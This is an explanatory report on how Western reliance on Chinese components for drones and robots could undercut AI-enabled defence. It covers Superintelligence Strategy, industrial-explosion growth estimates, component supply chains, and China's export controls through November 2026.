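# Western dependence on Chinese supply chains for drones and robots as a risk in the age of AI

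## The argument that dependence on Chinese hardware could undercut AI-enabled defence

Drones and robots let software act on the physical world. Drones here are usually small, uncrewed, battery-powered aircraft with four rotors, or one-way attack aircraft with similar parts. Robots include the arms that weld cars and newer machines with human-like bodies (humanoids) or four legs (quadrupeds). The United States and its allies buy many of these machines from China. Their own manufacturers also get many components from China: motors and the rare-earth magnets inside them, battery cells, camera sensors, and flight controllers (the small computers that read a drone's sensors and set the speed of its motors).

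The concern arises because AI can be scaled up much faster than hardware production. Once a laboratory has trained a model, it can copy the file to another data centre within hours and run as many instances as its chips allow. Manufacturers have to wind the motors, press the magnets and solder the boards for every drone, and a factory that makes ten thousand a month cannot make a million the next month, however much better its designers become. A country could therefore lead the world in AI and still lack machines to use it with, if those machines or their components come from a rival that can stop selling them.

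### The passage in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states should handle AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The argument starts from the premises that drones are increasingly pivotal on the battlefield and that a military invention helps only the state that puts it to use. The example given is the tank, which Britain pioneered and Germany used to greater effect. A thought experiment about missile defence applies the second premise to AI. Even if a superintelligent system produced a brilliant design, the state that owned the design could build it only as fast as its existing industry allowed. Many states rely on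 China for drone and robot components. If China withheld them "at a decisive juncture", those states would have AI that they could not turn into military strength.

The tank example supports the conclusion less than the missile-defence thought experiment does. Germany had no more tanks than France and Britain in 1940, but it had better ideas about how to use them. That supports the claim that adoption matters, but it isn't evidence about supply, and only the thought experiment connects AI to factories.

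The argument takes up about two paragraphs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a mechanism but leave the size of the problem open. They give no figure for how many drones or components come from China, and neither do the works they cite at that point. They also rank this dependence below the reliance on Taiwan for AI chips. Schmidt has a commercial interest in the subject. His move into drones was public knowledge by early 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, and the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025) names him as chief executive of a company that agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year.

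Hendrycks and colleagues want a large, secure supply of drones, but they concede that states with masses of drones could escalate a conflict by accident. They propose hotlines between governments and other confidence-building measures, which let each side check what the other intends before it responds. That seems sensible, but a hotline is only as fast as the officials using it, and an exchange between automated swarms might unfold too quickly for them to intervene.

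The public debate about the paper has mostly been about its central proposal rather than drones. Under this proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, focus on this proposal and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, justifies the threat as self-defence, but neither argument settles any question about drones.

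The drone argument depends partly on whether MAIM works. If rivals can reliably stop each other's bids for superintelligence, no state will get the breakthrough in missile defence that superintelligence might design, and component shortages will matter in more ordinary wars fought with less advanced AI. If MAIM fails and the United States pulls ahead, its need for Chinese components becomes one of the few means China has left to restrain it. Ending that dependence would protect the United States from coercion, but it might also make China readier to resort to sabotage.

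Others have reached the same conclusion about supply. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls for a domestic supply chain for "physical actuators, like robotics and drones". In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Ferguson expects the balance of power to shift rapidly towards China and other innovative countries as AI, drones and robots combine, unless the United States and Europe change course dramatically.

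### Robots that build robots

Hendrycks and colleagues treat industry as a limit on what AI can do for a state. Other writers consider what happens once AI starts to enlarge industry, and in that scenario the dependence looks considerably worse. Under the "industrial explosion" hypothesis, AI-run robots build factories, the factories build more robots, and physical production grows very fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this idea to military power in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 work *Situational Awareness*. He imagined multiplying robot factories that would give the leading country "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones".

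*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and advising each one in real time. More productive workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and people moving from office work to manual work might double it again, a combined gain that the paper rounds to about tenfold. There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so demand then leads to the use of robots, until machines can do every task needed to make more machines. Growth then compounds because the workforce itself can be manufactured.

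They estimate the speed in two ways. First, US manufacturing adds value each year equal to roughly half the value of its buildings and equipment, which suggests that such capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might at least halve that time. Second, they consider a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night at twice an average labourer's pace. It would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months, excluding the cost of building new factories quickly. From both estimates they arrive at a doubling time of around a year, though their appendix also mentions "a few years" and they describe the work as a rough research note. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also allows for doubling times of months, even if the robots' own earnings fund all the growth.

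In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, assumes that the economy reinvests all its output, and looks for the fastest growth at which every industry still gets what it needs. Let x be the list of outputs, A the inputs and replacement equipment used up per unit of output, B the capital tied up per unit of output, and g the growth rate. Output has to cover both what is used up and the new capital needed for growth, so x ≥ Ax + gBx, and the answer is the largest g for which some workable x exists. In a longer technical treatment, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder finds values of g from 0.53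 to 0.71 a year once he includes the cost of robots and computing, which means output doubles every 12 to 16 months.

The robots are a small part of this calculation. A $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, while the factories and power stations around it take far longer. Binder's example of a cheap humanoid already on sale is made by Unitree, a Chinese firm, and costs around $13,500.

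An economy also takes time to reach full speed. Binder calculates that energy output, his best proxy for the size of the whole economy, would take 4.3 years to double for the first time at present working hours, or 2.4 years if every plant ran around the clock. Including construction time lengthens the faster case to about four years. Machine tools are scarce in that early period, so a country that starts with more of them speeds up sooner.

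### What a ninefold head start is worth

Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Multiplying the doubling time by log2 of the production ratio gives the lead in years. If one country makes nine times as many robots as another and both double their production yearly, the smaller producer will reach the larger one's present output in log2(9), or about 3.2, years. Factories in China install roughly nine times as many industrial robots a year as factories in the United States.

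The smaller producer never catches up in this example, because by the time it has grown ninefold, so has the other. Faster growth shortens the lead in years but doesn't change the ratio. The lead is 6.3 years if production doubles every two years and 1.6 years if it doubles every six months, but in both cases the smaller producer's military would face nine times as many drones as it has. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* is four to eight months if production methods can change to suit the robots.

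The calculation assumes equal growth rates, but China's may be higher. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* he expects China to grow somewhat faster because its economy uses more labour. Learning by doing might also let whoever builds more robots speed up sooner, since Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before improvements in technology doubled the growth rate. If the larger producer doubled every ten months and the smaller every twelve, a ratio of nine to one would become eighteen to one in five years. With the rates swapped, the smaller producer would need almost sixteen years to catch up.

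Yearly installations are also a crude proxy for production capacity, because they count robots where they are used rather than where they are made. A car plant in Ohio, for example, may install arms from Japan. The installations are also of industrial robots such as welding arms, not drones or humanoids. Comparing China with the United States alone leaves out allies that make their own robots. The 3.2-year figure illustrates how a ratio converts into time, but it is a poor forecast.

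A less visible assumption, that each side can double its output without the other's components, matters more for the dependence on China. Binder's transition model does not test it, because the model holds existing trade fixed. In an input-output table every product has a fixed recipe, so a motor plant with no magnets makes no motors. If China cut off components and the smaller producer's output stood still for a year while the larger one's doubled, the ratio between them would rise from nine to one to eighteen to one, and the lead from 3.2 years to 4.2. If both sides then grew at equal rates, the wider gap would be permanent, whereas today a year's stoppage in one industry is an expensive interruption.

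### Could AI replace the missing suppliers?

An obvious reply is that a country with very advanced AI would not stay dependent for long. Its AI could redesign a motor around different magnets, plan the new factory and guide inexperienced workers through unfamiliar jobs. The industrial-explosion literature supports this reply. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain comes before robots are built in large numbers. In Binder's transition model, the sectors that would have to make the substitutes, machinery and primary metals, grow fastest and double within months, because current US output is so far below what rapid growth would require. Binder also finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, so a country could afford to pay a lot for components from elsewhere.

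The problem is the delay before the first new plant opens. Binder notes that most factories take one to two years to build and that specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. The best case he cites, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took about six months, but it was built in China and so is weak evidence that Western countries could build as quickly. His model also has only 71 sectors, which means it groups rare-earth magnets with a much larger industry. A result in which "metals" double within months is therefore weak evidence about one refining step that happens mostly in China.

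An army cut off from Chinese components needs new suppliers to start delivering before its stocks run out. In a hypothetical example, an army holds 100,000 drones, loses 30,000 a month and can build 10,000 a month without Chinese components, so it runs out after five months. If new suppliers need 24 months and deliver nothing until then, the army needs 480,000 drones, or the parts for them, in stock at the start. If AI cuts the wait to eight months, the army needs 160,000, so with its 100,000 it would still run out three months before the new supplies arrive.

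AI would probably make the problem of a surprise cut-off much smaller without removing it. It would help much more if a government used it to develop substitutes years ahead, because the government would then have ended its dependence before anyone could exploit it. But China would have AI too, and would already have the factories, which limits how much a general improvement in engineering could narrow China's lead.

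### War and peacetime pressure

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say what a decisive juncture would look like. The natural reading is war with China, but the broader claim is that China could use its position without fighting anyone. If the danger existed only in such a war, the argument's importance would depend on how likely the war was, and armed forces could plan for the danger as they would for any other shortage.

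A country depends on China for a component when it buys a large share of its supply there. China can exploit that dependence only if its government can stop the flow, including through middlemen in third countries, if buyers run short before they find a substitute, and if China is willing to accept lost sales and retaliation. A country that imports nine-tenths of its motors from China but keeps two years' supply in stock is in less danger than one that imports a single type of sensor, has no spares and knows of no other maker.

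In a war with China, lost sales would hardly matter to China, and stockpiles would decide the outcome. In peacetime, lost sales matter much more and stockpiles much less, because buyers have time to find other suppliers and every restriction gives them a reason to. Western governments could also retaliate, most obviously by tightening limits on the AI chips that China wants. That threat would be powerful if advanced chips turned out to be the slowest thing to scale up in an industrial explosion. Binder is sceptical that they would be, but commenters under his first post disagree. On this view, China could use its peacetime leverage only once or twice before it lost its effect.

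China can apply pressure without imposing an embargo. Officials can delay an export licence, or refuse one manufacturer and approve another, at little cost to China's trade as a whole, and the buyer may never learn whether the cause was government policy or routine administration. China can also restrict supplies during a war it is not fighting in, as Ukraine has found. The threat alone may be enough. A government that knows its drone makers would stop work within three months has a reason to give way in a crisis over Taiwan, and nobody outside its internal discussions would know that the components were the reason it did.

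Dependence on Chinese hardware could therefore undercut defence even without a war with China, although leverage short of war is weaker and does not last. The most dangerous case is probably between the two, in a short crisis where China cares more about the outcome than about its future customers and buyers have no time to adapt. The first years of an industrial explosion would fit that description unusually well, because machine tools would be scarce, new plants would still be under construction, and a year's delay would permanently double the gap.

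## How much of a drone or robot comes from China

DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, makes more small drones than anyone else, but nobody outside the company knows exactly how many. It declined to share market data with The Spokesman-Review, and analysts have to estimate its market share from other evidence. Their estimates range from two-thirds to 96%, largely because they count different things.

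The highest figure comes from counting drones in the air. Most drones in the United States have to broadcast an identifying signal called Remote ID, and university researchers working for the Federal Aviation Administration used 166 sensors at 64 sites to detect it. DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI had made more than 96% of the drones detected up to November 2025, and Skydio, the largest US maker, slightly more than 1%. The sensors miss homebuilt drones and many first-person-view (FPV) models, the fast type that a pilot steers through video goggles and that Ukraine uses for attacks. In a study of Remote ID that DroneLife covered, barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. If DJI's drones broadcast more reliably than others, 96% is too high. Most of the models detected were also light camera drones, some several years old, so the figure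 is better evidence of what Americans fly for recreation than of what they will buy next year.

Estimates of sales are lower, and they vary even for the same market. For small commercial drones, ABI Research put DJI's share at 66.6% in 2021, while CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* reports around 90% worldwide. DroneXL cites a range of 76% to 90% by sales volume. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* puts DJI above 80% of the world commercial market and at 90% of the American consumer market. "Commercial" can mean every drone that civilians buy or only those that businesses use, and analysts can count either drones or revenue. If one firm sells 90 drones at $1,000 and another sells 10 at $15,000, the first has 90% of the units but 37.5% of the revenue.

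Four-fifths seems a reasonable middle estimate for civilian drones. *DJI still dominates the 2025 drone market* (The Drone Girl, 2025) reports a similar share outside the United States. DJI made 83.48% of the drones that Dedrone, which sells drone-detection equipment, detected in 2025 across parts of Europe, the Middle East and Asia. None of these figures covers the drones Western armed forces fly. US law bars the military from buying Chinese drones, so it depends on China for components instead. DJI's civilian sales matter to the military mainly because they help pay for the factories that make those components.

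DJI won its position through price, scale and nearby suppliers. SemiAnalysis compares it with GoPro, the American camera company, which launched the Karma drone in 2016. GoPro designed in California and did most of its manufacturing in Asia, so each new prototype took several weeks, while DJI could get any part it needed from a Shenzhen factory within hours. DJI's competing model cost $999, against $1,099 for the Karma, had 50% longer battery life and could avoid obstacles. Some Karmas lost power in use, and GoPro recalled them and later left the market, citing poor margins. Competitors have also accused DJI of flooding the market with subsidised drones, and *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, mentions alleged Chinese dumping that cut prices by 70% in 2015. Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for policy, because a tariff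 can offset a subsidy but can't bring suppliers closer to designers.

### Inside a quadcopter

War on the Rocks' *Mapping America’s Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) divides the parts of a typical quadcopter into eight categories and roughly counts the American companies in each. Some of these companies are on approved lists, while others only claim to meet the US law that restricts Chinese parts in military drones. A company that makes several kinds of part appears in several categories, so adding the counts together would count some companies more than once. The weak points listed in the table come mainly from Tollast, who interviewed 18 specialists in drone design, manufacturing and use, and from CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, which analyzes the materials in drones.

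| Category | What it does | US companies | Weak point outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Holds the other parts | About 36 | Carbon fibre output is slow to expand |
| Flight stack | Keeps the drone stable and sets motor speeds | 17 | Cheap, older types of chip |
| Rotors and motors | Lift and steer the drone | 16 | Rare-earth magnets |
| Battery | Supplies power | About 10 | Cells, refined lithium and graphite |
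| Datalink | Carries commands and video | 17 | Video transmission chips |
| Navigation | Works out position, even under GPS jamming | 6 | Few suppliers |
| Camera | Shows the pilot the scene, by day or in infrared | 16 | Germanium for infrared lenses |
| Payload | Does the job, such as an explosive or a jammer | 16 | No obvious one |

The government's own lists are shorter. In June 2026, the Blue List had 67 complete drones whose supply chains officials had checked, and a companion catalogue had 135 companies selling approved parts.

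The flight stack (the flight controller, the speed controllers that drive the motors, and their software) is the part that American companies have succeeded in making. The Pentagon stopped buying drones with Chinese flight stacks in 2020, and War on the Rocks credits that ban with creating a strong group of domestic makers. Their products are more expensive, however. In 2025 Tollast found compliant flight controllers at over $90, plus another $90 for a matching speed controller, while a Ukrainian supplier sold comparable sets from the Chinese firm SpeedyBee for $70. American makers also rely on other companies for their chips. A common processor comes from STMicroelectronics, a European company that recently expanded production in China. In a 2024 US survey of 200 circuit-board manufacturers, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

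Dependence on China looks worse for batteries, because China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for the negative electrode. A new lithium mine in Australia does not help much if the ore still goes to China for refining. An industry figure told DroneLife that most drone customers stockpiled Chinese cells in 2024 and 2025. Alternatives are starting to appear. DroneLife (2026) reported that Badland Batteries opened a plant in North Dakota in October to make drone cells from American and allied materials.

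Dependence on China for drone cameras varies by type. Sony makes image sensors for ordinary drone cameras and is moving 90% of its camera production from China to Thailand. Gimbals, the mounts that keep a camera steady, were once a DJI speciality, but a Vietnamese firm now sells them and Taiwanese researchers consider them a strength of Taiwan's industry. Infrared cameras are harder to source without China because their lenses use germanium, and China dominates the supply. South Korean companies make infrared sensors for drones but depend on Chinese germanium.

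Even Taiwan, which leads the world in chip manufacturing, has trouble with datalinks. The video transmission chips that Taiwanese firms buy can cost up to ten times as much as those that DJI designs and Chinese suppliers make. Running a factory for older types of chip costs about 20% more in Taiwan than in China, so production costs explain little of that gap. Volume probably explains more, because DJI can spread the cost of designing a chip over millions of drones.

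In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published a visual analysis of the components in military quadcopters and China's advantages in manufacturing and cost. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, complained that it left out "the dozens of U.S. companies that have plunged into drone component manufacturing". The later War on the Rocks count confirms that dozens of such companies exist.

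But the *Journal*'s case was about cost and scale, and a longer list of suppliers doesn't address either. Inbox.lv's *China Catastrophically Outpaced the U.S. in the Drone War*, a summary of the newspaper's reporting, puts the price of some American military quadcopters at over $15,000, at least three times that of a comparable Chinese drone, and identifies batteries and motors as the main obstacles. The director himself told Congress the same month that the Pentagon has long favoured quality over quantity in weapons (West, 2026, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*). That may be one reason American drone makers had so few orders large enough to justify building factories.

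### From motor to magnet to rare earth

Drone motors are simple enough for hobbyists to build by hand. A speed controller switches current through copper coils, and the changing magnetic field pulls on a ring of permanent magnets, turning the rotor. The hard parts are making ten thousand identical motors cheaply, as the head of the US drone company Unusual Machines told Tollast, and finding the magnets.

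Those magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. A mine digs up ore containing a mixture of rare earths, a refinery separates out the neodymium, and another plant turns it into metal and alloys it. A magnet maker then grinds the alloy to powder, presses it into shape, heats it until the grains fuse (sintering) and magnetises it. China produces about 90% of both the world's neodymium and its sintered magnets. Ore mined elsewhere often goes to Chinese plants for the last steps, which Western companies moved abroad two decades ago because of their environmental and capital costs. An American company that winds the coils, machines the housing and assembles the motor in the United States may therefore still have to stop work if a Chinese magnet maker stops shipping.

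Buyers can ask for non-Chinese magnets, but one drone specialist told Tollast that they would cost ten times as much. US factories were due to meet only about 10% of American demand for these magnets across all industries in 2025. European production was expected to reach 2,000 tonnes that year, with the first orders filled for carmakers. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced could need 576 tonnes a year by 2027, almost 30% of Europe's expected 2025 output.

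A rough check suggests this estimate assumes a very large build-up. CSIS puts the magnets in a small motor at 5 to 15 grams, or 20 to 60 grams for a quadcopter's four motors. At those weights, 576 tonnes would be enough for about 10 to 29 million drones a year.

Stockpiling magnets for drones looks feasible because each drone uses so little magnet material. The magnets for a million quadcopters weigh 20 to 60 tonnes, and a single large wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms, as much as thousands of drones. A government could store several years' supply in one warehouse, and CSIS recommends modest reserves of this kind. But it would have to buy the magnets before a crisis, in the shapes that its motor makers use.

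### Humanoids and industrial robots

China's share of the humanoid robot market is as high as its share of the drone market, but the humanoid market is tiny. *Embodied AI* (2026), by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts Chinese production at 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total. The bank Barclays estimates that China accounted for about 85% of deployments, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The estimates may differ largely because they use different world totals. Chinese production would be 85% of the around 15,000 humanoids shipped, as counted by the research firm Omdia, but 80% of the 16,000 sold, an estimate cited in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, each shipped more than 5,000,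 while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. One large American factory could change China's share of humanoids within a year or two, but not its share of drones.

A humanoid has many more moving parts than a quadcopter. Each joint needs an actuator, usually a motor with rare-earth magnets and a reducer, which is a set of gears that lowers speed to increase force. Some joints use a screw to turn rotation into straight-line motion. Sensors measure position, force and the surroundings, and a battery powers everything. Chinese electric-car makers already buy batteries, cameras and laser sensors in bulk, so several have moved into robots. According to MERICS, China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components.

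China also depends on foreign suppliers. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. A Chinese assessment of motors, reducers, screws and sensors graded Japan A, China and Europe B, and the United States C. Most large Chinese robot companies also use Nvidia's chips or software. SemiAnalysis describes Unitree's G1 humanoid as containing no American components, but MERICS lists Unitree among the first buyers of Nvidia's latest robot computer and notes that it trains its robots in Nvidia's simulator. Both could be right if the first claim covers only the parts inside the basic G1. A Western government that lost access to Chinese actuators could withhold some of these foreign products in return.

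No sound comparison exists of what a humanoid costs with and without Chinese parts. The closest is SemiAnalysis's estimate that a robot arm modelled on the UR5e, a common factory model, would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. An arm with no Chinese content would probably cost even more, because many parts with an American label rely on Chinese parts and materials. Prices of finished humanoids are less useful because the machines differ so much. MERICS lists the G1, which is the size of a child, at about €11,650, Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800, and Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a heavy industrial machine, at over €120,000.

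Industrial robots are a much bigger business. Factories in China installed 295,000 of them in 2024, more than all other countries combined and nine times as many as the United States. But China has only 166 robots for every 10,000 workers, compared with 818 in Singapore and 1,220 in South Korea. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, because subsidies depend on those purchases.

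Western buyers have good alternatives to Chinese industrial robots. Chinese companies supplied 57% of the robots sold in China in 2024, up from about a quarter a decade earlier, but only 31% of those in the country's car industry. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company, and Japan's FANUC still lead in the most precise models. The installation figures therefore reflect how much China can manufacture, but they are only weak evidence that Western factories depend on Chinese robots.

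### Volume and the time to replace a supplier

A company on an approved list may still depend on China. Companies report their own compliance with the US law, and until recently a loophole allowed Chinese motors in drones on the Blue List. The Pentagon often does not know which firms supply its main contractors. According to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026), the Commerce Department found many US drone makers "highly dependent on foreign sources" for motors, speed controllers and batteries. The published summary gives no percentages and does not separate China from allies such as Japan.

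The number of companies also doesn't show how much they make. In mid-2025, three leading US manufacturers could together produce about 48,000 small drones a year, and Taiwan expected to make 10,000 military drones that year. Ukraine is aiming for more than seven million one-way attack drones in 2026. Even if American output had grown tenfold since mid-2025, it would be about 7% of Ukraine's target. In July, the Pentagon official in charge of building up the industry conceded that US output was still a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026).

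Market share is a poor guide to how long a buyer would need to replace a supplier. If China had 90% of the market for plastic propellers, there would be little danger, because a factory elsewhere could start moulding them within weeks. Estimates of how long the whole industry would need vary widely. According to UAS Vision's *Silicon Valley’s Military Drone Companies Have a Serious ‘Made In China’ Problem*, Trent Emeneker, who leads the Defense Innovation Unit team that approves drones, has said that China could shut the industry down worldwide for a year. Experts cited in the *Journal*'s reporting thought that the infrastructure to mass-produce the minerals for motors and batteries could take a decade or more. These estimates are compatible, because a drone maker might find a Korean battery supplier within a year and still depend on Chinese graphite for a decade.

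## What happened when China restricted supplies

China has repeatedly restricted exports of drone and robot inputs since 2023, which gives some evidence of how long buyers need to adapt. Most of the restrictions were licensing rules, which require a Chinese exporter to tell the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) what it wants to sell and to whom, then wait for approval. Outsiders can rarely tell a refusal from a slow approval, so the effects are hard to measure.

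### The first drone controls

China's first controls aimed specifically at drones took effect in September 2023. They required licences for certain engines, lasers, radios and long-endurance drones, and put temporary limits on some consumer models. A year later the government dropped the temporary limits but added infrared cameras, targeting lasers and precise motion sensors to the controls.

The 2024 rules also restricted drones that were not on the list. Exporters may not sell an unlisted drone if they know, or should know, that the buyer will use it for military purposes, according to *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*, from the newsletter chinatechbite. A Chinese factory therefore can't lawfully sell even a cheap quadcopter to a Ukrainian brigade, but it can sell one to a shop in Poland if it has no reason to suspect that the drone is bound for military use. A rule like this is more likely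 to reroute trade than to stop it. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, an Associated Press report (Kullab 2026), describes this happening in Ukraine, where parts kept arriving, but later, at higher prices and often through intermediaries.

### Skydio's batteries

In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio over US arms sales to Taiwan, where the company had sold drones to the national fire agency. Skydio had moved most of its supply chain out of China but still bought its batteries there. Adam Bry, its chief executive, told customers that new suppliers would not be ready until spring 2025 and that until then each drone would come with only one battery.

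Skydio could still deliver drones, but customers could not fly them as much. Its main model flies for up to 40 minutes on a battery, which crews then normally swap for a charged one. If recharging takes twice as long as flying, a crew with three batteries can fly almost continuously, while a crew with one can fly only a third of the time.

The Skydio case is the clearest, because the target, the missing part and the expected delay of about six months are all public. A wider cut-off would probably do more damage. Skydio was one fairly small customer looking for spare capacity at battery makers outside China. If every American drone maker lost its Chinese cells at once, they would all be bidding for that capacity.

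### Rare earths, germanium and the two-month extensions

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Neodymium, the main rare earth in drone and robot magnets, was not among the seven. But the list did include dysprosium and terbium, and magnet makers often add a little of one or the other so that a magnet keeps its strength when hot. The rule probably affects the motors in a humanoid's joints more than a quadcopter's motors, because joint motors sit in tight housings that trap heat, while airflow from the propellers cools a quadcopter's motors.

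The best-documented effect on a robot maker was at Tesla. In April 2025, Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected production of the Optimus humanoid, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not have a military use. Tesla had hoped to build thousands of the robots that year and shipped a few hundred at most. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to magnets, since Musk has also said the robot's hands are very hard to engineer. The evidence of lost output is firmer in the car industry, where Ford stopped a plant in Chicago for about a week in May because it was short of magnets.

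China went much further in October 2025. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a widening of the rare-earth rules, along with new controls on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology. In November, after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China suspended these measures for a year. They were hardly in force long enough to stop a factory, so they provide little evidence of how buyers cope with a shortage. They are better evidence that threatening a shortage can help in a negotiation.

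The pause was due to end in November 2026. China extended it on 9 November, but only until 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licensing rules were never part of the pause and still apply.

China has handled germanium, which is used in infrared lenses, similarly. In December 2024 it banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. It suspended those rules in November 2025, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027. A separate clause of the 2024 notice still bans exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes. The suspension therefore helps an American company that makes infrared cameras for firefighters much more than one that makes them for attack drones.

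A Chinese trade researcher told the state-run Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension also keeps buyers uncertain. A company can restock in two months, but investors deciding whether to fund a germanium refinery outside China need to know what germanium will sell for in five years.

### Ten American companies and a stricter review

In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to ten American companies. Those listed in Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) include Red Cat and its subsidiary Teal Drones, which make small military drones; Aveox, which makes electric motors; and MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a magnet supply outside China. Exporters had to halt current shipments immediately, and the ban also forbids anyone in a third country to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to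 the ten companies. Exporters can apply for a licence in special circumstances, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

The ban may have done the drone makers little harm at first. McNabb (2026), in *China's Export Restrictions on Red Cat Highlight a Bigger Challenge*, wrote the day after the announcement that the ban might not immediately disrupt production. That is plausible, because US law already keeps many Chinese parts out of military drones, and China had banned dual-use exports to American military users in 2024. The ban could hurt the magnet companies more if they need Chinese equipment or materials to get their plants running. However, it is less than six months old, and companies with parts in stock might not be affected yet.

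On 5 August 2026 MOFCOM extended its restrictions to all American buyers. According to MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026), officials must individually review every export to the United States of drones, key components and related technology on the dual-use list, and exporters can't use simplified procedures. In *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, McNabb (2026) expected slower deliveries rather than immediate shortages.

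The slower deliveries should affect fewer products than the announcement suggests, because the list left out most ordinary parts. According to chinatechbite, it generally did not cover common batteries, low-power motors, standard cameras or short-range video links. It also did not cover several of DJI's best-known drones. At the time, a drone that could fly beyond the operator's sight needed a licence if it could stay up for an hour, or if it could stay up for 30 minutes and also take off and fly steadily in gusts above 46.3 km/h. Neither the Mavic 3 Pro nor the Matrice 400 stays up for an hour, and DJI rates both for winds of 12 metres a second, or about 43 km/h.

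### Which drones the November rules cover

China revised the list on 18 November 2026, this time for buyers everywhere, and loosened some of the controls. Chen (2026) explains in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that flight time alone now makes a licence necessary only for drones that can fly for at least three hours. Drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can handle strong gusts stay on the list, but exporters can get a certificate by filing the required information before each shipment instead of applying for a full licence. The tank limit for spraying drones rose from 20 litres to 80.

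The rules for components became stricter. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 49 of 2026 covers a brushless motor designed for drone propellers only if it meets all four criteria. The table compares these criteria with representative figures for a motor of a size common on attack drones with seven-inch propellers. Such a motor weighs about 50 grams and turns about 1,300 times a minute for each volt, so its speed without load on a 22-volt battery is about 29,000 rpm (1,300 × 22).

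| Test | Motor needs a licence if | Typical small attack drone motor | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated voltage | At least 48 V | About 22 V | No |
| Rated power | At least 3 kW | About 1.2 kW at peak | No |
| Power for its weight | At least 3 kW/kg | About 24 kW/kg at peak | Yes |
| Rated speed | At most 3,000 rpm | About 29,000 rpm without load | No |

The small motor fails three of the four tests by a wide margin, so the motor rule leaves out the drones that Ukraine builds by the million. Motors on the larger ten-inch attack drones turn more slowly, at around 20,000 rpm, but that is still far above the limit. A quadcopter with four of the listed motors would have at least 12 kW of power, enough for a large crop sprayer or a heavy bomber drone. The propeller rule also leaves out small drones, because it covers only carbon-fibre blades that measure at least 762 mm from the centre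 of rotation to the tip. The same measurement on a seven-inch propeller is about 89 mm.

Autopilots may be the exception, because MOFCOM requires a licence for any autopilot specially designed for a drone, whatever its performance. The flight controller on a cheap attack drone mostly keeps the drone stable while a pilot steers, and the rules do not make clear whether such a controller counts as an autopilot. If officials decide that it does, the rules will affect small drones far more than the motor thresholds alone would.

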